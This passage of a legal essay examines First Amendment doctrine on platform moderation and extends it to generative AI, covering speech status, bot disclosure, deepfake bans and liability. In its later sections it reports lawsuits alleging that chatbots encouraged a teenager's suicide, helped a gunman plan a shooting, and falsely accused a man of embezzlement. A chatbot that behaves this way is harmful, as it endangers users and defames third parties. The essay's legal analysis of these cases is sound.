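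Both counts can therefore be right about different questions. Five justices treated the curation of a feed like Facebook's as expression, and a lower court that ignored that view as dicta would risk reversal. The sceptical count is more useful in disputes about other services or other ways of sorting posts, where Barrett's vote in particular is uncertain.

### Weighing three sets of interests

In February 2025 Langvardt and Rozenshtein published *Beyond the Editorial Analogy*, which proposes how lower courts should handle this uncertainty. They want courts to stop asking whether a platform is an editor, because they doubt that one label fits every kind of content moderation. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, a court would instead examine the burden a particular law places on expression and the government's justification for it, taking account of three groups.

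A platform's interest depends partly on its size and on how it presents itself. A niche site that promotes a viewpoint has a stronger interest than a huge one that presents itself as a public square. Users have an interest in access, because private companies may now control more of their speech than the government does. The public has an interest as listeners, who can be harmed if hate speech and disinformation take attention away from more valuable speech. The later version of the test gives platforms and listeners more weight than the 2020 version, which made users' speech decisive.

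A rule that only forbade platforms from suspending a candidate's account shows how the weighing might work. It would burden Facebook little, since Facebook already accepts almost everyone, but it would considerably burden a site run for supporters of one party. Candidates and their followers would benefit. Other readers would lose little if the platform could still demote spam and honor their blocks, and much more if it could not. The rule might therefore be valid for Facebook and invalid for the party site, and its validity could depend on whether it let platforms demote spam.

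The two scholars name three kinds of regulation that could survive such review. Content-neutral design requirements, such as the slowing measures Langvardt favoured in 2020, would govern how a service works regardless of what people say on it. Procedural protections would govern how a platform makes decisions, for example by requiring it to explain removals, although Florida's law already contained such a duty and a platform would have to give millions of explanations. Narrow access rights would protect a limited class of speakers, such as candidates, from a limited set of sanctions.

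Paying close attention to how a law works has some historical support. *Moody v. Netchoice and Telecom Law's First Amendment* argues that the quality of the legislative and regulatory process has long driven the outcomes of telecommunications cases, and that scholars have made too much of levels of scrutiny and technical differences between industries.

### Objections

One objection is that the First Amendment leaves almost no room for such rules. In *Antitrust enforcement and protected speech*, a paper from the technology policy group TechFreedom, Boulton (2025) argues that consumer protection law cannot change platforms' moderation decisions without passing First Amendment scrutiny, and "likely cannot change them at all". If a court decides that an access rule favors certain content, strict scrutiny applies and the rule will probably fail. Florida's protection for candidates and journalists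 could fail this way even with the suggested repairs, because a platform must check who is speaking, and sometimes what they say, to know whether the rule applies. Design requirements are easier to defend because they can apply to every post.

Monteiro makes the opposite objection, that procedural duties leave the companies in charge. Monteiro directs this criticism at the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, Balkin and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Regulation of this kind works when the government can set a goal and leave the method to companies, as it does with workplace accidents. It can also work for illegal content such as fraud. But the First Amendment prevents officials from prescribing which lawful opinions deserve attention, so for most speech they have no goal to set. Making platforms keep their own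 promises does not solve the problem, because companies can make their policies vaguer, as they have done with privacy policies.

Monteiro does not direct this argument at Langvardt, but it applies to the safe harbour Langvardt proposed in 2018. If a platform needs only clear policies that it follows in good faith, it can qualify with restrictive ones. If the policies must also be "well-drawn", an agency or court must decide what good speech rules contain, which brings back the danger of government control.

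Monteiro would instead divide power between users and the company, under a plan called "platform federalism". Communities of users would have primary authority over content rules and ranking, the company would keep a list of limited powers, and the two sides would settle the boundary through collective bargaining. Platforms would have to adopt this structure to keep their immunity for users' posts. The plan addresses who governs more directly than Langvardt's procedural rules do. But it relies on the kind of bargain over Section 230 that Langvardt rejected in 2018, and a platform that refused it would lose its immunity and so have a reason to delete anything legally risky.

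Another weakness of the case-by-case test is that its results are hard to predict. A legislature would not know whether its rule was valid until a court had weighed three sets of interests for each service, and judges who disliked a platform's politics could weigh those interests against it. Large companies can afford years of litigation, but a small forum may change its policies to avoid it. The established categories offer more guidance in principle, although recent cases suggest that their results are also hard to predict.

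### How courts have ruled since *Moody*

In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld two internet laws under intermediate scrutiny. *TikTok v. Garland* concerned a federal law that would ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court treated the law as content-neutral because it targeted a foreign adversary's control of the platform, not what users posted there. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages, reasoning that the burden on adults was incidental to keeping minors away from material they have no right to see. *TikTok* helps Langvardt more because it shows that a legislature can single out a platform for a special characteristic without triggering strict scrutiny, though neither case involved a duty to carry speech.

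Much of the litigation in the lower courts has concerned laws that protect minors, and it often depends on how a statute defines a social media platform. A trial court held in 2024 that Utah's definition was content-based because it singled out sites where people interact socially. In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit found a similar definition in a newer Florida law content-neutral, reasoning that it described a form of expression and not a subject. The Ninth Circuit also treated a California law on personalised feeds as content-neutral in 2025, although that law's definition was not limited to social media.

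Laws that exempt sites because of their content have fared worse in court. In 2026 a trial court applied strict scrutiny to a Virginia law limiting minors' time on social media because the law exempted services devoted mainly to news, sports or entertainment. A size threshold looks safer for the kind of statute Langvardt proposes. Before *Moody*, the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits both rejected the argument that covering only the largest platforms called for heightened scrutiny, but the Supreme Court set aside those opinions on other grounds, so they are no longer binding.

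Disclosure rules have had some success in court, though Langvardt expected them to help users less than any other remedy. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have applied a less demanding test and upheld requirements to publish factual and uncontroversial information about terms of service.

Langvardt and Rozenshtein expected *Moody* to undermine the industry's strategy of attacking whole laws, and this has partly happened. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit declined to find that a California law on services likely to attract children was content-based in all its applications, because the court lacked the information to compare the protected applications with the unprotected ones. But trade groups have kept winning preliminary injunctions, and in a Louisiana case the court could rule on the law's application to particular platforms without reaching the facial challenge. Many of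 these cases were still pending as of late August 2026.

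## What the argument implies for AI systems that generate content

Langvardt has apparently published nothing about generative AI. The University of Nebraska College of Law's list of his articles includes nothing on it, but that list ends in 2019. His work since 2015 on when the First Amendment covers software is the best guide to how he might treat a chatbot.

### Four ways to protect an algorithm

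Langvardt's *Four Modes of Speech Protection for Algorithms* (2020), a book chapter, separates four constitutional arguments that, he writes, have little if anything to do with one another. Langvardt lists them in his CV without mentioning chatbots, but each has a counterpart there:

- An algorithm might utter speech, as a chatbot seems to do when it answers a question.
- It might be speech, as when a researcher publishes a model's source code for others to study.
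- A speaker might use it as a prop or illustration, for instance by running a small model in a lecture to show how it picks up prejudice.
- It might be a communications technology, such as a translation system that lets two people correspond.

A law can regulate a chatbot's answers and the publication of code separately. For example, liability for a chatbot's answers wouldn't stop a researcher from publishing code.

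Courts have the most experience with the argument that code is speech. Langvardt, in *The Doctrinal Toll of Information as Speech* (2016), described a near consensus among courts that the First Amendment covers code and virtually every flow of data on the internet. He worried that this would dilute the protection of ordinary speech, though he did not expect it to stop governments from regulating 3D-printed guns or digital currencies.

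The law of strip clubs shows how a weakened First Amendment test can spread to other areas. Zoning rules for nude dancing depend on content, but the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny because the rules supposedly targeted crime and falling property values. Courts later adapted that reasoning to computer code, as Langvardt recounts in *Crypto's First Amendment Hustle* (2023).

In the 1990s, the State Department required permission before anyone could share encryption code abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to present a paper with his code, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in 1999, although it later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing. Langvardt found no other case in which a court had applied strict scrutiny to a regulation of code. Langvardt also counted nine judicial opinions between 2000 and 2023 that went beyond the pleadings on a free speech challenge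 to such a regulation, and the government won every time. Courts generally ask whether the government was targeting the ideas the code expresses or what the code does.

One of the nine cases bears directly on AI. A company sold software that told customers when to buy and sell, and the Second Circuit upheld a rule that made such sellers register with a financial regulator. Because customers were supposed to follow the signals mechanically, the court saw the customers as a conduit between the program and the trade. Langvardt has not extended this reasoning to AI, but under it an AI agent's order to a brokerage would get little First Amendment protection, while the same model's explanation of interest rates would have a much stronger claim to it.

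### What carries over from content moderation

Langvardt's argument from scale is about companies that judge other people's posts, and applying it to chatbots is an inference he doesn't make himself. Part of it fits chatbots well, because a developer sets one body of rules for millions of exchanges that nobody could review one by one. If the developer trains its model to avoid a subject, every user gets the same refusal. An official who wanted less discussion of that subject would need to persuade only a few companies. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel in September 2026, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that government control over the information and viewpoints people get from AI was probably the largest First Amendment danger in the field.

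A chatbot's refusal to write something causes a different injury from a platform's removal of a post, though. The author of a post that Facebook deletes loses an audience, but when a chatbot refuses to write a satirical poem about a senator, no third-party author loses anything. The user loses some help, but can often get it from another chatbot, and can still write the poem and post it. The case for a right of access to chatbots is therefore much weaker than the case for access to a dominant social media platform. It is stronger for someone who depends on the chatbot, such as an immigrant who uses it to write in English.

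The test that Langvardt and Rozenshtein proposed in 2025 weighs the interests of platforms, users and the public. For generated content, these groups correspond to developers, people who write prompts and people who read the results. A person who writes a prompt may be a speaker or a listener. Someone who has a chatbot draft a letter to the editor is using a tool to speak, and FIRE emphasises this use when it compares AI with the printing press and the camera. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects is a listener. Sunstein (2024) covers both cases in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, arguing that restrictions on AI may raise serious constitutional issues when they affect human speakers or audiences, even though AI itself is not human.

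The editorial analogy also changes when a developer's own system composes the words. The company looks less like a cable operator passing along someone else's programmes. But no employee chose the words or read them before they reached the user, whereas a newspaper editor would have.

### Whether anyone is speaking

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that when ChatGPT produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The system has no rights of its own. Its developer designed it to produce almost any message, including many the developer has never considered and would reject. The user who asks a question is not the speaker of the answer, any more than a person who questions a librarian is. Salib still allows some protection, because the First Amendment also limits laws on tools that help people speak and listen, such as loudspeakers. He thinks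 this weaker protection leaves room for safety laws that restrict what models can output.

Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reach a similar result in "Speech Certainty", a 2025 article in the *Stanford Law Review*. They argue that a speaker must know what they are saying when they say it. An editor who approves a front page meets this condition, but the developer of a machine-learning system does not, because nobody can tell in advance what the system will produce. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, rely on the model's own lack of intention. They also conclude that if the output is not speech, users cannot claim a right to receive it.

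That last step is doubtful, because a listener's right need not depend on the speaker's. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail and did not ask whether the foreign senders had any. The mail had human authors, though, so the case does not settle what happens when content has none.

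Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a TechFreedom paper, builds on this right to receive information, arguing that Americans may encounter ideas from any source and judge them for themselves. He also extends *Moody* to the developer's choices of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. By September 2026 Barthold was a litigation fellow at NetChoice, which brought that case. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, also concludes that the First Amendment protects many chatbot outputs.

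The argument from developers' choices works better for some outputs than for others. A company that trains its model to refuse to write racist jokes has made a decision about what it will help people say. But if the same model invents a criminal record for a real person, nobody chose that output. An argument from listeners' rights doesn't depend on anyone having made a choice, but it doesn't obviously favour developers either, since readers also have an interest in not being deceived.

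Austin and Levy's condition also has a limit, because a user who reads a generated paragraph and then posts it knows exactly what is in it. The dispute about speakers therefore matters much less for that kind of text than for text that goes straight from the system to a reader.

### What judges have said so far

Two concurring opinions in *Moody* questioned whether the First Amendment protects the use of AI to remove posts. Justice Barrett imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let it decide what is hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights had then made an expressive choice. She was more comfortable with an algorithm that carries out a decision people have already made. Justice Alito, according to The Regulatory Review, questioned whether all moderation deserves protection, particularly when AI performs it. He pointed out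 that even the people who build such systems may not understand the systems' decisions. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch joined him, according to AEI's *The Supreme Court's Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas*.

If Barrett's distinction applied to chatbots, a rule against discussing a named candidate would look like editing, but a general instruction to be helpful would not. Most of what a chatbot writes results from general instructions like that. Four justices have expressed doubts that could hurt developers, but they raised them as questions, and none considered a reader's right to receive the output.

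The first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is protected speech left the question undecided. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had caused her 14-year-old son to kill himself. The company moved to dismiss the suit, partly on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech" at that stage. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the decision unfortunate, and FIRE filed a brief urging an immediate appeal. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that the judge let claims about defective design and missing warnings proceed by treating the service as a product for that purpose, without holding that it was one. The case settled in January 2026, so no appellate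 court reviewed the decision.

A Georgia court took a more traditional approach in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided the same month as Conway's order. A radio host sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. The judge applied the ordinary rules, much as if OpenAI were a publisher, and ruled for the company. She found, among other grounds, that the statement had no defamatory meaning in its context, which included warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

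Later disputes have not produced a settled rule. According to Techdirt's sharply critical post *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a federal trial court in San Jose held in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects a technology company when it blocks speech but not when it recommends speech. A chatbot's refusal is somewhat like blocking, so this reasoning could protect refusals more than answers, which would do little for people who want information.

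In October 2026, the parties to a federal suit over a shooting at Florida State University were disputing OpenAI's First Amendment defence. The plaintiff claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Florida's attorney general has separately sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the attorney general's suit to give other plaintiffs a model to follow and legislators a list of problems to address.

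### When there is too much to read

The volume of generated text raises a separate problem. Gus Hurwitz, a law professor who edited a 2024 book on media and technology with Langvardt, discusses it in a chapter called "Noisy Speech Externalities". He borrows from information theory, which treats a communication channel's capacity as limited. Once people receive more messages than they can process, another one may become noise and make the others harder to find. Even a true and lawful message can then harm other speakers and their audience, as a factory's smoke harms its neighbours.

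Suppose that 800 people comment on a proposed regulation and the agency has time to read 1,000 comments, so it can read them all. Then someone submits 99,200 generated comments, each polite and accurate. If the agency now reads 1,000 at random, it will read about eight of the original 800. The other 792 or so will go unread, even though nobody has censored them.

A content-neutral limit on automated submissions would address this directly, and has some support in the 1949 decision on sound trucks. But an operator could evade the limit by dividing the comments among thousands of accounts. Catching that would probably require people to prove who they are, which would burden those who criticize the government anonymously.

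The volume of generated content also adds to the difficulty Langvardt originally described. If machines post more on social media, platforms have more posts to judge and must rely more on software to judge them. Generated content could therefore increase the platforms' power over human speech even if chatbots raised no constitutional problem.

### A duty to disclose that a speaker is a bot

Langvardt has not applied the test of burdens and aims to the three rules considered here, so the results are inferences from his work.

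Langvardt's own state, Nebraska, has adopted a disclosure rule for chatbots. In April 2026, the governor approved *Legislative Bill 525*, which contains a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act. Chatbot operators must tell minors that they are interacting with AI, according to the McCook Gazette's *Nebraska lawmakers and educators wrestle with AI's growing influence*.

The editorial analogy leaves this disclosure rule open to challenge. A state normally could not make a newspaper print a notice about how it produced an editorial, and a court that saw the operator as an editor might apply strict scrutiny. Nebraska would argue for the more lenient test for factual disclosures. It would have a good chance of winning, but the outcome would depend on whether the judge treated the rule as interference with editing or as a factual disclosure requirement.

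The test of burdens and aims gives a clearer answer. The rule should survive because the one-sentence disclosure puts very little burden on the operator, doesn't block any of the system's answers, and gives a child important information about whether they are talking to a person.

A broader duty to label every post written with AI's help would be harder to defend under either approach. Someone who writes under a pseudonym and uses a chatbot to correct grammar is still the speaker, and readers might dismiss the post because of the label. A narrower rule could apply to accounts that post without a person approving each message.

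### A ban on election deepfakes

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls challenged two California laws from 2024 after posting a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an AI-generated imitation of her voice. One law banned distributing materially deceptive election content near an election, with an exception for labelled satire. The other required large platforms to remove or label such material. A federal trial judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the first law in October 2024. In August 2025 he ruled that the first law violated the First Amendment and the second conflicted with Section 230.

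The dispute over whether AI speaks made no difference to the first law. Kohls chose and published the video, so he would have ordinary speech rights even under Salib's theory. The law was content-based and faced strict scrutiny. California could not show that it needed a ban this broad when it could have relied on counter-speech or narrower rules.

Weighing the law's burden on speech against its aims would probably have led to the same result. Preventing voters from being fooled is an important goal, but the burden on satire was severe because the required label was so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

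The approaches might differ over a narrower ban, such as one on fake recordings that a viewer would take as genuine and that misstate when or where to vote. A judge weighing the ban's burdens and aims could uphold it fairly easily, since it would leave parody alone and protect people's ability to vote. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work. A platform told to remove such recordings could also object, under the editorial analogy, that the state was overriding its choice of what to carry.

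Some states have targeted the software instead. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in July 2026. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, condemns the technology but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". Based on the older cases on code, Minnesota could argue that it is regulating what a program does. That argument is less convincing when the program's function is to make pictures and the state objects to the pictures.

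### Liability for a chatbot's harmful advice

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Negligent AI Speech*, which introduces an article by the law professor Jane Bambauer, observes that careless speech has always existed on a very large scale. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit heard a case about two people who relied on an encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court ruled for the publisher, which had no duty to check the book's accuracy, and refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them more like instruments.

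If a developer is like a publisher, the mushroom case protects it from most suits over bad advice. If its output is not speech, a state can impose whatever liability it likes. Neither result is attractive. The first would protect a company that knew its chatbot was giving dangerous instructions and did nothing. The second would let states discourage speech through liability. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a court applying state defamation law is exercising state power, and that fear of damages narrows public debate, as the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* recounts.

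Suppose a chatbot that answers questions about medicines earns $5 million a year. Each year, its good answers prevent 200 injuries and its mistakes cause 20. If the company must pay $1 million for every injury the chatbot causes, however careful the company was, it will owe $20 million a year and shut the service down. There will then be 180 more injuries a year. Now suppose the company is liable only for mistakes that reasonable testing would have caught. Testing costs $1 million a year and would catch four of the 20 mistakes. The company will do the testing, prevent those four injuries and keep the service running.

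Langvardt and Rozenshtein reasoned about the Texas law in the same way. This approach favours liability for carelessness over automatic liability. It also favours specific duties, such as Nebraska's requirement that chatbots refer users who mention suicide to a crisis service. Under such a duty, the company knows what it must do and has little reason to refuse other questions.

Some defenders of AI speech rights would accept much of this argument. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) writes that the key question is what a regulation seeks to do and how enforcing it would affect speech. This is very close to the test Langvardt and Rozenshtein proposed for platforms, although Lyons starts from the position that many AI outputs are protected speech.
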